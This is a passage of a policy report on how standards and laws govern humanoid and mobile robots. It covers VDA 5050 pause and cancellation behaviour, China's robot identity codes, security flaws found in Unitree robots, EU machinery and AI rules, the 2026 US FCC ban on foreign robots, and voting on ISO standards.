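In automatic mode, a paused robot stops driving but completes any action its settings do not allow it to pause. After a cancellation, a robot that plans its own route must stop as soon as possible, while one that follows fixed lines may continue to the next stopping point. Finishing an action makes sense for a forklift with its forks halfway under a pallet, but it could be the wrong choice for a humanoid with someone's sleeve caught in its hand.

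The wireless link may also drop before the command arrives. The control system releases a robot's route in stretches, and VDA requires a disconnected robot to continue to the end of the stretch it already has. On a 30-metre stretch, a robot moving at 1 metre per second could keep going for half a minute. The operator may not know the connection is lost, because a broker that should receive a signal from the robot every 15 seconds can wait one and a half times as long, or 22.5 seconds, before it reports the loss. Releasing shorter stretches would reduce the danger but make the robot stop and start more often.

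Continuing to move after losing the wireless signal is tolerable for a driverless truck whose own safety scanner stops it when someone is in the way. VDA itself describes cancelling an order over a wireless network as unreliable. Wireless emergency stops generally do the opposite and halt the machine when the signal disappears, which could make a balancing robot fall.

If the command does arrive, the robot has to report that it has stopped. VDA 5050 treats a pause as complete when the robot "is not moving", and its definition of moving includes any change in the position of the robot's parts. A two-legged robot constantly makes small movements to keep its balance, so on a literal reading it could never complete a pause while standing. One maker's robot might report a pause while standing and another's only after sitting down, but the operator would see the same message.

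None of the interface's predefined actions tells a robot to sit, kneel or hold its position. Makers can add their own, so an operator with two makes of humanoid might need two different commands. The right posture also depends on the situation:

- A robot that freezes on its feet keeps hold of its crate, but it can still fall if its battery or balance software fails.
- A robot that crouches until its centre of mass is half as high also halves the energy that a fall would release. It needs time and clear floor to do so, and could come down on someone's foot.
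- If the robot has pinned a person against a shelf, both may be worse than backing away.

ISO 25785-1, the draft safety standard for balancing robots, would be the natural place to settle this, because the hazard comes from the robot rather than the message format.

Restarting a robot also raises the question of who has authority over it. On some robots, a button on the machine triggers the same pause as the remote command. If the site has set up its system to allow it, the control room can cancel that pause remotely, even if the worker who pressed the button is still standing in front of the robot. A full emergency stop should require somebody to reset it at the machine, but a frightened bystander will not know whether the button triggers an emergency stop or only a pause.

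*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to test human control of robots in the laboratory. Its measures include how quickly a person can override a robot, whether the robot still behaves correctly after an update, and whether its records show who ordered what. A standard could use the first measure to set a maximum delay between a person pressing stop and the robot stopping. The test would have to include lost messages, because a robot that responds instantly in a laboratory with perfect wireless coverage may respond much later behind steel shelves.

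People outside the control room may also be able to stop or change a robot. *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列* (陈, 原 and 李, 2026), a guide from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, advises companies to establish who can remotely update or stop a system and who holds the evidence of what it did. Different firms may build the robot's body, supply its AI model and run its cloud service. A contract can make one of them responsible, but that firm cannot stop the robot if the interface gives the stop command to someone else.

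### China's identity code for humanoids

On 22 May 2026, MIIT/TC08 launched a platform in Beijing to give every humanoid an identity code and follow it from development to recycling. Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) reports that CESI, the electronics standards institute, and the Chinese Institute of Electronics organised the drafting of the accompanying specification. The code has 29 characters:

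- two for the country of origin
- four for the manufacturer
- six for the model
- 17 for the individual robot

*2.8万台机器人有“身份证号”了* (陈, 2026), a *Global Times* article, reports that the committee consulted more than 50 makers, including Unitree and UBTech. CESI's Dong Jian said that compatibility and agreement were more difficult than the technology, because the leading makers already had numbering systems. The serial number therefore leaves room for a company's existing codes. By the launch, the platform had registered more than 28,000 robots of over 200 models. That exceeds IDC's count of worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026, so the total must include machines built earlier or not yet shipped.

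The specification requires every robot to have a code before it leaves the factory. Anyone selling or using a humanoid in China must have it on file, and a maker that finds a common defect must recall the robots immediately. People's Daily's *人形机器人有了“身份证”* (2026) adds that a repair firm replacing a key part needs authorisation from the "managing party", and must then relink the robot to its code and retest it. If the managing party is the manufacturer, the rule could also keep independent repairers out of the market.

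These duties are not yet law. Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) reported in June that only a group standard existed, a voluntary document from an association, and that mandatory national standards were in preparation. In August, MIIT's draft guideline for humanoid standards called for common rules on identifiers, coding and identification, according to Xinhua. The ethics standard that the ministry proposed in December would require an unalterable code.

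CESI's deputy head, Yu Xiuming, told the *Global Times* that uniform rules would support mutual recognition abroad and strengthen China's voice in the industry. The format would be easy to export because its country codes follow a Chinese standard based on ISO's two-letter codes. Other countries would want to know who assigns the manufacturer codes. For cars, the American engineering society SAE International assigns them on ISO's behalf. Robot makers outside China might accept a similar arrangement, but would probably object to applying to a committee under MIIT.

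### Recalls, accident tracing and surveillance

An identity code is most obviously useful in a recall. Suppose a maker discovers that one batch of knee motors can seize up. If it knows which robots contain those motors and who has them now, it can warn the right owners even after the robots have changed hands. The code alone is not enough, because two robots with consecutive numbers may contain motors from different batches. The maker also needs records of parts and repairs, so the rule on retesting and relinking after a repair is one of the more valuable ones. The published accounts apply that rule to hardware and do not mention new control models.

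After an accident, the code shows which machine was involved but not why it moved. Xie Shaofeng, who chairs MIIT/TC08, argued in the *People's Daily* article that without a reliable, real-time chain of data it is hard to tell a user's mistake from a defect. In the stop-command example, investigators would need to know the robot's operating mode and software version, when the command left the control room, and whether it arrived. VDA 5050 lets the control system send a robot a request to store a log. A standard would also have to specify what the log contains and ensure that someone other than the maker can read it.

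The same records could let the state or a manufacturer watch the people around a robot. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* describes the platform as a live record of joint wear, battery condition, maintenance and work environments, and links it to the Chinese government's wish to see how AI is used. The article should be treated with some caution because it credits the launch to an innovation centre in Hubei, while the Chinese reports name the ministry's committee in Beijing. Those reports describe codes, filings and technical files, but do not mention a continuous feed from every robot.

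The officials' own plans give better grounds for concern. Yu said that the system would make robots controllable in every region, and Guangming Daily lists electronic geofencing among the next standards. A geofence keeps a robot inside or outside a set area. This can protect people, for example by stopping a delivery robot from entering a playground. A robot can enforce the boundary itself from a stored map. But if it has to report its position to a central server, whoever runs the server can also learn where its owner lives or works.

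Regulators do not need all this data for recalls. A register could hold the code, the parts and a way to contact the owner, while detailed logs stayed on the robot until an accident gave investigators a legal reason to read them. Countries that adopt the 29-character format can do this because the code works just as well without a live connection.

### Would Chinese cryptography divide the market?

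Cheung argues that China will require domestic cryptography in its humanoids, and that this will make it harder for the robots to work with foreign systems and may give regulators access to the robots. Cheung cites no clause from a robot standard and relies again on the membership of MIIT/TC08. One member, Zhu Hao, heads a standards institute at the China Academy of Industrial Internet, which also serves as the ministry's centre for applying cryptography.

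Zhu's presence makes some requirement plausible, but the published evidence does not yet show one. Chinese press accounts of the identity specification do not mention a particular cipher. In March 2026 China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued a study of security for industrial embodied AI, *工业具身智能安全标准化研究* (2026). The study is meant to guide future standards and is not binding.

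Requiring robots to support Chinese ciphers would not necessarily make them incompatible. ISO and IEC have included SM4, the once-secret cipher behind China's wireless security standard WAPI, in an international encryption standard. Ordinary internet connections begin with the two sides agreeing on a cipher they both support, so a robot that offered both Chinese and foreign ciphers could connect to either kind of system.

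Interoperability would suffer if a rule allowed only Chinese ciphers or only encryption modules approved in China. China's 2019 Cryptography Law leaves most commercial use voluntary but sets stricter rules for critical infrastructure. A humanoid in a power substation may therefore face requirements that one in a shop does not, and a foreign maker might have to build a special version for critical infrastructure.

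A government that wants to read a robot's messages needs the keys or the cooperation of whoever runs the server, and it could get either one regardless of which cipher the robot uses. Foreign buyers should therefore pay at least as much attention to who issues the robot's certificates and stores its keys as to its cipher.

### Security flaws in robots already on sale

Researchers have already documented security weaknesses in commercial robots that bear on who controls them. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined Unitree's G1 humanoid and found that it sent sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without telling its operator. They consider this a breach of European data protection law. They also found weaknesses in its encryption, yet called its security design the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, which suggests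 that others may be less secure. The lead author works for Alias Robotics, a company that sells robot security, and the paper recommends AI-based defences of the kind it develops. The recommendation should therefore be treated with care, though this commercial interest is not a reason to dismiss the measurements.

*Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) reports ten weaknesses in another Unitree product, the Go2 robot dog. They affect its initial setup, its online accounts and the protection of its built-in software. Some could let an outsider claim a robot that had no registered owner, or remove the rightful owner from the account. Such a flaw would undermine every rule about authority in the stop-command example, because the robot would treat the wrong person as its owner.

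Security flaws extend beyond one company or country. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of four-legged robots, found that security varied greatly with price, update arrangements and intended customers. It describes Boston Dynamics' Spot as a benchmark for the field, but also reports several significant flaws in a robot that military forces use to guard perimeters. Products from the same maker can also share a flaw. Unitree's humanoids and robot dogs share some software, so security rules written only for humanoids could leave the same flaw unaddressed in the robot dogs.

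Standards could have prevented much of this with fairly ordinary requirements. They could require makers to:

- give each robot its own credentials and check the owner's identity during setup
- protect service ports, and accept only software that carries the maker's digital signature
- tell the operator what data leaves the robot, where it goes and how to turn off anything that is not essential
- provide a contact for reporting flaws, and state how long security updates will continue

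Europe's baseline security standard for consumer devices, ETSI EN 303 645, has covered most of these points since 2020, including disclosure of the data a device sends back. A robot standard would also need to address physical consequences. For example, a robot should not install an update while carrying someone, and it should keep enough balance control to lower itself safely if an update fails.

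Manufacturers need an update channel to fix flaws quickly, but the same channel lets them, or anyone who gains control of their servers, alter or disable robots in another country. The US import ban cites this kind of remote access. Blocking updates would leave known flaws in place, so a better rule would let owners decide when to install updates and require that the previous version stay available and every remote command be recorded. This protection would work the same way regardless of which country the servers were in.

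## How laws and import rules give standards force

A robot maker can ignore most standards until a law, a customer or a border official requires compliance. The European Union sets safety requirements in law and makes standards the easiest way to meet them. China can make a standard mandatory or tie public funding to a recommended one. The United States leaves most robot safety to employers and private standards bodies, but since July 2026 it has barred new foreign-made mobile robots, regardless of their safety record.

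### The EU's machinery rules

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers robots from any country and states its safety requirements in general terms. For example, a power failure or lost network connection must not create a hazard or cause a moving part or held object to fall. A bolted arm can meet this requirement with brakes, but a two-legged robot carrying a crate seems to violate it by design unless it has enough stored energy to lower itself first.

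The Regulation also requires autonomous mobile machines, where relevant, to let a supervisor stop them remotely or move them to a safe position. A maker that relied only on the fleet interface VDA 5050 might struggle to prove compliance, because a stop command sent through it can get lost.

Specific figures for force, distance and stopping time come from *harmonised standards* rather than the law itself. These are European standards whose references the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities presume that a product following such a standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, so an inspector who disagrees has to show why. A manufacturer may prove compliance another way, but must then justify each design choice itself.

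Compliance also matters after an accident. Under new EU liability rules for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, a court will presume that a robot was defective if an injured person shows that it failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The maker then has to prove otherwise.

### When a robot needs an outside assessor

Makers assess most machines themselves, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. The Regulation lists the exceptions in an annex with two parts.

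| Type of machine | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Not in the annex | The maker, even if no harmonised standard exists |
| Part B, such as certain saws and presses | The maker, if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise an outside assessor |
| Part A, including some machine-learning safety systems | Always an outside assessor |

The annex does not name humanoids, but a humanoid needs an outside assessor, known as a notified body, if it has a system with "self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning to ensure a safety function. A learned controller that lowers the robot to the floor after someone presses the emergency stop seems to perform a safety function, since the robot would otherwise fall. But the Regulation does not define "self-evolving", and a maker could argue that a model it froze before sale does not evolve. That argument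 is weaker if the maker sends out a retrained model every few weeks.

A maker can avoid the question by giving all safety functions to a separate, conventional system, but this may be impossible for a two-legged robot that needs its learned controller to lower itself gently to the ground. The makers of the robots most likely to fall therefore have the strongest reason to argue that balance is not a safety function. ISO 25785-1, the draft safety standard for balancing industrial robots, could weaken that argument if it classes a controlled descent as a safety function.

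The Regulation also covers changes after sale. Anyone who alters a machine in a way its maker did not plan can take on the maker's legal duties if the change creates a new hazard and calls for extra protection. The definition of such a change includes software changes and mentions extra measures to keep a machine stable. A warehouse that installed another company's walking software could therefore become the legal manufacturer of its robots.

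### How ISO 25785-1 could enter EU law

The European version of the draft, prEN ISO 25785-1, became a project on 9 January 2026 under CEN/TC 310, an automation committee of the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). Its scope and exclusions match those ISO gives for the international text. Under an agreement between ISO and CEN, the two organisations can vote on the same draft in parallel. China and the United States vote in ISO but not in CEN. If CEN approves the text, its members must publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

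A standard approved by CEN creates a presumption of conformity only if the Commission publishes its reference. Assessors working for the Commission first compare the text with the law, and an annex to the standard shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements. The Commission can also publish the reference but exclude a clause from the presumption. In January 2015 it excluded the visibility clause in the European standard for earth-moving machines. Makers could still follow the clause, but doing so no longer created a presumption that drivers could see well enough. The Commission could also exclude a weak clause on falling robots.

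The Regulation will probably have applied for at least several months before ISO publishes its standard. Until then, makers of balancing robots will have to show directly that their robots meet the general legal requirements. Many will probably use the draft standard as a guide, so it could influence the first humanoids in European factories before any country has approved it. The eventual presumption of conformity will apply only within the standard's scope, so it will not help makers of humanoids for shops.

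This process lets engineers from outside Europe influence what EU law means in practice. If a Chinese or American expert persuades ISO's working group that a controlled crouch is a safe response to an emergency stop, and neither CEN nor the Commission objects, European inspectors will have to presume that the crouch is safe.

### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would originally have added a second set of duties for some machines with AI in their safety functions. In July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus removed machinery from the products directly subject to the Act's high-risk duties. The Commission can instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules.

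The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July and also postponed the high-risk duties, to 2 December 2027 for uses of AI that the Act lists, such as hiring and managing workers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys.

A warehouse humanoid is therefore mainly subject to the Machinery Regulation. The 2027 date could still affect it if its software also monitors workers' performance or assigns them tasks based on their behaviour. Since February 2025, the AI Act has also prohibited systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

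Makers reasonably wanted one set of rules and one assessment. But the AI Act's high-risk duties cover training data, record-keeping and human oversight in more detail than the Machinery Regulation does. The Regulation does require some records, including a five-year log of the safety software versions installed after sale, which would help accident investigators. It does much less to regulate training data, such as whether the data included any falls.

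A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, deals with remote attacks. From 11 December 2027, makers of connected products must design them securely and fix flaws throughout a stated support period. The same requirements apply to Chinese, American and European robots.

### Mandatory and recommended standards in China

China's Standardization Law reserves mandatory national standards for matters such as health, personal safety and national security. Nobody may make, import or sell a product that fails to meet one. In 2011 and 2013, China issued its versions of the two parts of ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, as mandatory standards. It could do the same with an ISO standard on balancing robots.

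MIIT's nine proposed mandatory standards for humanoids are still plans to begin drafting. Under the WTO treaty, a mandatory standard is a technical regulation, so China would have to notify other members of any draft that could significantly affect trade and that departs from international standards, and give them time to comment. Foreign makers would then have a formal chance to object, even though none has a seat on MIIT/TC08, the ministry's humanoid committee.

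A recommended standard can also have legal consequences. A Chinese company that publicly declares its product follows a standard must meet that standard. The Product Quality Law defines a product defect partly as a failure to meet national or sector standards that protect people and property, and it does not expressly limit these to mandatory standards. A lawyer for an injured worker could therefore cite the recommendation that humanoids slow down near people, although a court might not accept it as a binding limit.

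### Certification, public purchasing and subsidies in China

China's compulsory certification scheme, CCC, covers listed products such as cars and household appliances. Robots have a voluntary mark called CR. MIIT/TC08's plan for a safety-based market access system suggests that officials want something stronger than a voluntary mark for humanoids.

Agibot announced in 2025 that its A2 humanoid had obtained the CR mark, European certificates and authorisation from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). These approvals are not equivalent, since the FCC's authorisation covered the robot's radio equipment and not physical hazards such as the robot falling on someone.

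Public purchasing can make a voluntary test hard to avoid. In China the state funds many of the laboratories, classrooms and data centres that buy humanoids. If a data centre's tender gives points for a high grade under MIIT/TC08's grading standard, a maker without a test result is likely to lose the contract. MIIT has used a similar method with industrial robots. Its 2024 conditions for robot makers are voluntary, but the ministry publishes a list of companies that meet them, which officials can consult when deciding which firms to support.

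Subsidies can give a standard force by making certified products cheaper for buyers. Suppose a certified humanoid costs 300,000 yuan and the city refunds 30% of the price, but only for certified robots. A factory then pays 210,000 yuan. A competitor without the certificate would have to cut its price to the same level, which few makers could afford for long. A maker that wants to sell in that city therefore needs the certificate, even though no law requires it.

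This approach is quicker than legislation, and officials can revise the conditions as the technology changes. But the money goes to products that do well on whatever the standard measures, which so far is mostly ability. Foreign governments may also overlook the requirement, because a condition in a city's tender attracts far less attention than a draft regulation notified to the WTO.

### Workplace safety law in the United States

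American law does not generally require a robot to pass a safety assessment before sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates employers rather than robot makers, and has no standard specifically for robots. It relies mainly on a 1970 law that requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious injury. When OSHA accuses an employer of ignoring a hazard, it can cite a consensus standard such as R15.06 as evidence that the industry recognises the hazard. Until a standard covers the risk of humanoids falling, employers can more easily dispute what they should have done about it. The maximum fine for a serious violation was $16,550 in 2025, a small sum for a large warehouse company.

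Electrical equipment at work generally needs approval from a laboratory that OSHA recognises, such as UL Solutions. These laboratories can assess robots using standards such as UL 1740. Insurers and corporate buyers may ask for more. American standards carry considerable weight, but often only after someone has been hurt, when a lawyer can use a maker's failure to follow a consensus standard as evidence of poor design.

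Writing a private standard into a regulation can also keep outdated design requirements in force. Congress let OSHA adopt existing consensus standards quickly during the agency's first two years. As a result, its forklift rule referred to a 1969 design standard for more than 50 years. Today's first tests for humanoid robots could likewise stay in regulations after they become outdated.

### The Covered List entry of July 2026

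The FCC's Covered List names communications equipment that the government considers an unacceptable security risk. The agency cannot authorise equipment on the list, and nearly every electronic device that emits radio energy needs authorisation before anyone may import or sell it. On 28 July 2026 the FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to the list.

A group of agencies convened by the White House made the security judgement, not the FCC. According to a public notice from the FCC (2026), the group sent its determination on 27 July, and the law then required the FCC to act on it. The listing took effect the next day. *Tip of the Spear*, a commentary from the law firm Holland & Knight (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026), calls the mechanism "brutally fast, flexible and hard to judicially unwind". No standards committee could act that quickly, but a committee has to answer objections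 first.

The definition covers far more than humanoids. According to *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, it includes ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), work at a distance from a human operator, and have a sensor, controlling software and a data connection of at least 200 kilobits per second. Robot dogs, warehouse vehicles, delivery robots and heavier household robots can qualify. The definition excludes fixed industrial arms, drones, connected cars and medical devices.

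The agencies justified the listing by arguing that dependence on foreign robots leaves the United States exposed to supply disruptions, and that attackers could take control of networked robots or use them to spy on people. Their evidence included a flaw that exposed camera images and floor maps from thousands of household robots in 2026. The research on Unitree's robots shows that such risks are real, but the rule does not test for them. Sidley points out that coverage depends entirely on where the hardware comes from. An American-built robot with enough American parts is therefore outside the listing even if its software was written abroad and is easy to break into.

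The rule also applies regardless of a robot's physical safety. It bars a new Swiss robot that meets every relevant ISO standard but does not affect an American robot that often falls over.

The ban applies only to new models. According to a fact sheet from the FCC (2026), companies may keep importing and selling models that the agency has already authorised, owners may keep using their robots, and the listing does not affect federal purchases. Agibot could therefore keep selling in the United States the A2 version that the FCC authorised, but would need special approval for its successor.

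Robots already on the market may become harder to improve. Until at least 1 January 2029, the FCC allows software and firmware updates that reduce harm to American consumers. Sidley notes that this permission does not cover hardware changes. A foreign maker that wanted to strengthen a weak knee joint or move a badly placed stop button could therefore need a waiver first, and the older, possibly more dangerous version would stay on sale in the meantime.

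### Working through the domestic-content test

The rule treats a robot as foreign-produced unless it meets the Buy American standard for domestic products, which the government normally uses for its own purchases. The maker must manufacture the robot in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65% of the total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029.

Suppose an American company builds a robot from $20,000 worth of parts, including $12,000 worth of domestic parts. The domestic share is 12,000 ÷ 20,000 = 60%, so the robot fails. The table shows how different changes would affect the result.

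| Version of the robot | Domestic parts | All parts | Domestic share | Result through 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | $12,000 | $20,000 | 60.0% | Fails |
| Japanese parts replace the Chinese ones at the same price | $12,000 | $20,000 | 60.0% | Fails |
| A $2,500 American part replaces a $2,000 foreign one | $14,500 | $20,500 | 70.7% | Passes |
| Foreign suppliers cut their prices by a fifth | $12,000 | $18,400 | 65.2% | Passes |

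A discount from a Chinese supplier could therefore make the robot legal without any change to its parts, while switching to suppliers in an allied country would not help. Both versions that pass would fail the 75% test in 2029. Assembly costs do not count as component costs, so using expensive American labour to assemble the robots does not improve a maker's result.

A waiver for off-the-shelf products may offer a way around the component test. Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds* notes that the waiver, which is in the same procurement rule, would leave only the requirement to manufacture in the United States. The law firm Morgan Lewis' alert *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) also mentions the waiver. But procurement law defines an off-the-shelf product as one that already sells in substantial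 quantities. A new robot cannot go on sale until the FCC authorises it, so on a literal reading no new model could qualify for the waiver before authorisation. On a looser reading, the robot in the example would pass even with no American parts.

The rule may change. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) reports that the government revised an earlier listing of foreign drones within two weeks because it was too broad, and later exempted toy drones. Officials listed power inverters on the same day as robots and narrowed the definition of inverters within a month.

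### Conditional approvals and the first hardware waiver

A foreign maker can apply for "Conditional Approval" from the Department of War, as the US Defense Department is now called. Sidley reports that applicants must disclose their ownership, suppliers, and the origin of the robot's design and software. They must also state how many people they will hire in the United States, how much factory space they will add and how much they will invest. The department's decisions are final, and applications are due by 1 January 2028. Sidley's account of the application mentions no requirements concerning falls, contact forces or emergency stops.

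The first approvals came on 9 September 2026. They went to four robotic lawn mowers from the Swedish company Husqvarna, according to *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots*, a report by the consumer site Vacuum Wars. The approvals show that a foreign maker can get through the process, but a lawn mower from a NATO country is a much easier case than a humanoid.

On 22 October the FCC granted the chipmaker Intel a one-year waiver. Reuters' *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices* (2026) calls it a waiver from the ban and quotes the FCC's concern about disruption to domestic chip manufacturing. EconoTimes' *FCC Grants Intel One-Year Waiver for Specified AGVs at U.S. Semiconductor Facilities* (2026) describes it more narrowly, as permission to continue using, maintaining and modifying certain driverless vehicles that carry materials inside Intel's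 American factories. Intel had used the vehicles for more than 20 years, had found no proven domestic alternative, and was not sure the rule covered them.

The law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* identifies this as the first waiver for hardware changes to an already authorised robot, and the firm expects the FCC to consider others while it prepares permanent rules. Intel received an answer six days after it applied. A small warehouse with a faulty robot has a weaker claim to national importance and may have to wait longer.

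### The House's GUARD Act provision

Six days before the FCC acted, the House of Representatives passed its annual defence bill. *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026) reports that Section 163 of the bill would prohibit the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating humanoids linked to designated adversaries, including China, Russia and Iran. The provision comes from a broader proposal by Representative John Moolenaar, the *GUARD Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which provides for adding certain humanoids and robot dogs to the Covered List.

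Accounts of the defence bill differ on how much of that proposal survived. Chen writes that the bill left commercial sales alone. *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (2026), a statement from the House Select Committee on China, which Moolenaar chairs, says that the bill also requires the Pentagon to begin determining whether to ban Chinese robots nationwide. Both could be right if the bill orders a review but does not itself restrict sales.

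The FCC's listing has since made a nationwide review less important, because it already bars new models. It does not replace the restriction on military purchases, because it does not apply to federal buyers. The House provision would restrict purchases by the Pentagon but not by civilian agencies.

The provision was not yet law in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House bill with a version from the Senate Armed Services Committee. The two chambers still had to agree on a single text. If the provision becomes law, it will restrict military purchases based on the maker's country, but it will set no safety requirements for the humanoids that soldiers use.

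### China's response and the critics' case

China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies. It promised to take "all measures necessary" to defend them, Chan reports. One analyst told Chan that the ban would deprive Chinese makers of an important future market and protect American developers from price competition, but would not slow China's humanoid industry much, given its manufacturing base and other export markets.

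Beijing could retaliate by restricting the supply of parts. A commentator quoted by The Robot Report says China refines more than 90% of the rare earths used in magnets and makes more than 90% of sintered permanent magnets. Many electric motors in robot joints use such magnets. If China restricted exports, American manufacturers would have trouble building robots at all, even if they were willing to pay for domestic assembly.

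American technology companies object to the cost. CCIA (2026), a trade association, estimates that the FCC's Covered List actions in 2026 could cost $5.3 billion over five years, or about $7.7 billion if the agency adopts further proposed rules. Its policy site, Project DISCO, puts the cost of restrictions based on the place of manufacture at about $4.4 billion. The association's members could bear some of these costs. The estimates also include other products, such as routers, so they do not show the cost of the robot ban alone. Project DISCO also argues that equipment made in an allied country poses a different security risk. That argument does not depend on the cost estimates, and the government's treatment of Husqvarna supports it.

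### What each approach rewards

The three governments give makers different reasons to change a robot.

| | EU machinery rules | Chinese standards and funding | US import rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a maker gains from | Meeting safety requirements, usually by following a standard | Following the standards that officials and public buyers favour | Building in the United States, mostly from American parts |
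| Who checks | The maker or a notified body, then national authorities | Certifiers, ministries and public buyers | The FCC and the Department of War |
| A new foreign robot with a good safety record | May go on sale | May go on sale, but could miss out on public money | Barred without Conditional Approval |
| A domestic robot that often falls | Authorities can order its withdrawal | Could still score well on tests of ability | Unaffected |

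The European approach comes closest to rewarding safe design, but it depends heavily on the quality of the standard and on makers' honesty when they assess their own machines. China's mandatory standards could work in much the same way once they exist. For now, China's strongest incentives come from industrial policy, so makers benefit from meeting whatever target the ministry has chosen. This can improve safety quickly if the target is a safety measure, such as fewer falls per thousand hours.

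The US import rule gives a foreign maker no reason to build a safer robot. If Unitree made its next humanoid fall half as often, its chances of getting past the listing would not improve. American workplace rules address safety, but they apply to the employer, who usually cannot redesign the robot.

### Does the ban weaken the US voice on safety?

One argument is that the ban gives American makers the home market they need before they can influence standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* contends that no American company can rationally invest in a cheap, open robot platform while it competes with subsidised Chinese production. Unrestricted imports would also entrench the Chinese platform, along with its developers, spare parts and data. The ban would create demand for an "American Unitree" by keeping new Unitree models out.

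If that happened, it could affect safety standards. American warehouses would gain experience with American humanoids, whose makers would have accident data and staff to send to ISO. Laboratories would build their equipment around American test methods. In the two-bloc game, the United States would then have a stronger fallback and could refuse a poor common standard. Foreign makers that moved production to the United States to gain market access might also join its standards committees.

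The opposing argument is that a country gains influence over safety standards by writing rules that others can adopt. Germany's pain limits spread because other countries could use them. If the United States requires robots to contain 65% American parts, other countries can only respond with similar rules favouring their own industries. The ban also treats Japanese, South Korean and European makers much like Chinese ones, although the United States needs their countries' votes in ISO. American laboratories may find it harder to obtain and test the newest Chinese humanoids, and would then know less about the machines that American delegates have to discuss.

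The case of drones gives some reason to doubt that protection will be enough to create a domestic industry. The commentator in The Robot Report notes that, after years of restrictions on the Chinese maker DJI, the United States still has no competitive mass-market producer of consumer drones. The American company Skydio left the consumer market in 2023. The earlier drone restrictions were less complete than the robot ban, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it suggests that buyers can lose a cheap foreign product without gaining a domestic one.

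The ban's damage to American influence is more certain than its benefit, because the damage begins as soon as allies' products are shut out, while a domestic industry will take years to develop. The government could keep the ban but reduce the damage by exempting hardware repairs that make an existing robot safer and by counting parts from allied countries towards the 65%. It could also require applicants for Conditional Approval to submit results from a published test of stability and contact force. Foreign makers would then have a reason to use an American safety test, and American committees could use the results to judge whether the test works.

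## What influence other states and firms still have

China makes most of the world's humanoid robots and the United States controls entry to a rich market, but neither can write an international standard alone. Other governments can vote on standards, set conditions for imports and fund tests. Firms can withhold a component or refuse to insure a robot. Most of these powers are stronger before buyers have built large fleets around one design.

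### Votes and posts at ISO

A minority of national standards bodies can block a draft ISO standard. In 2016, the first enquiry draft of ISO 45001, on managing health and safety at work, failed because more than a quarter of the votes were against it. The committee revised the text, a second draft passed in 2017, and ISO published the standard in March 2018.

A determined sponsor can reverse a failed vote on a standard. Microsoft's document format, OOXML, failed in September 2007 because only 53% of the responsible committee's members supported it. After revisions and heavy lobbying, enough countries changed their votes for it to pass in March 2008. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed unsuccessfully.

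A blocking group also needs experts to write replacement text. Suppose each expert attends three meetings a year at €2,500 each and works on drafts for 40 days at €500 a day, for a total of €27,500 a year. If nine countries send two experts each, they spend €495,000 a year. If they share six experts and submit the same comments, they spend €165,000, or about €18,000 per country. Most governments can afford that, but the members would have to agree on what the text should say. Japan and South Korea build robots and may resist a costly test that a country with no robot industry would welcome.

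A country with one very good engineer can gain influence by having that engineer lead a standards project. The project leader for the second part of ISO's standard on balancing robots, for example, would draft the first wording on aisle widths and on who may come near the robots, but could not keep a clause that the other experts rejected.

### What importing countries ask of robots

Governments in Southeast Asia, the Gulf, Africa and Latin America can decide which certificates a robot needs before anyone sells or uses it there. Few of their current rules were written for humanoid robots.

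| Country | Rules most likely to affect a humanoid |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Radio approval, plus a voluntary 2021 document, TR 93, on how robots communicate with lifts and automatic doors |
| Saudi Arabia | Radio approval, and a certificate of conformity for products that Saudi technical regulations cover |
| Kenya | Inspection before shipment, against Kenyan standards or approved alternatives |
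| Brazil | Radio approval, and a workplace machinery regulation, NR-12 |

Brazil's rule, NR-12, gives ISO the most influence. It treats robot systems that follow ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 as meeting its safety requirements, so Brazil already accepts the German pain limits in its factories. None of these rules sets a test for a robot that falls when its power goes off.

Projects financed by China sometimes follow Chinese standards. Chinese companies built the railway from Addis Ababa to Djibouti to Chinese standards, largely with Chinese loans. China also lent most of the money for the Hungarian section of the Budapest–Belgrade line, but EU law required the builders to install European train control there.

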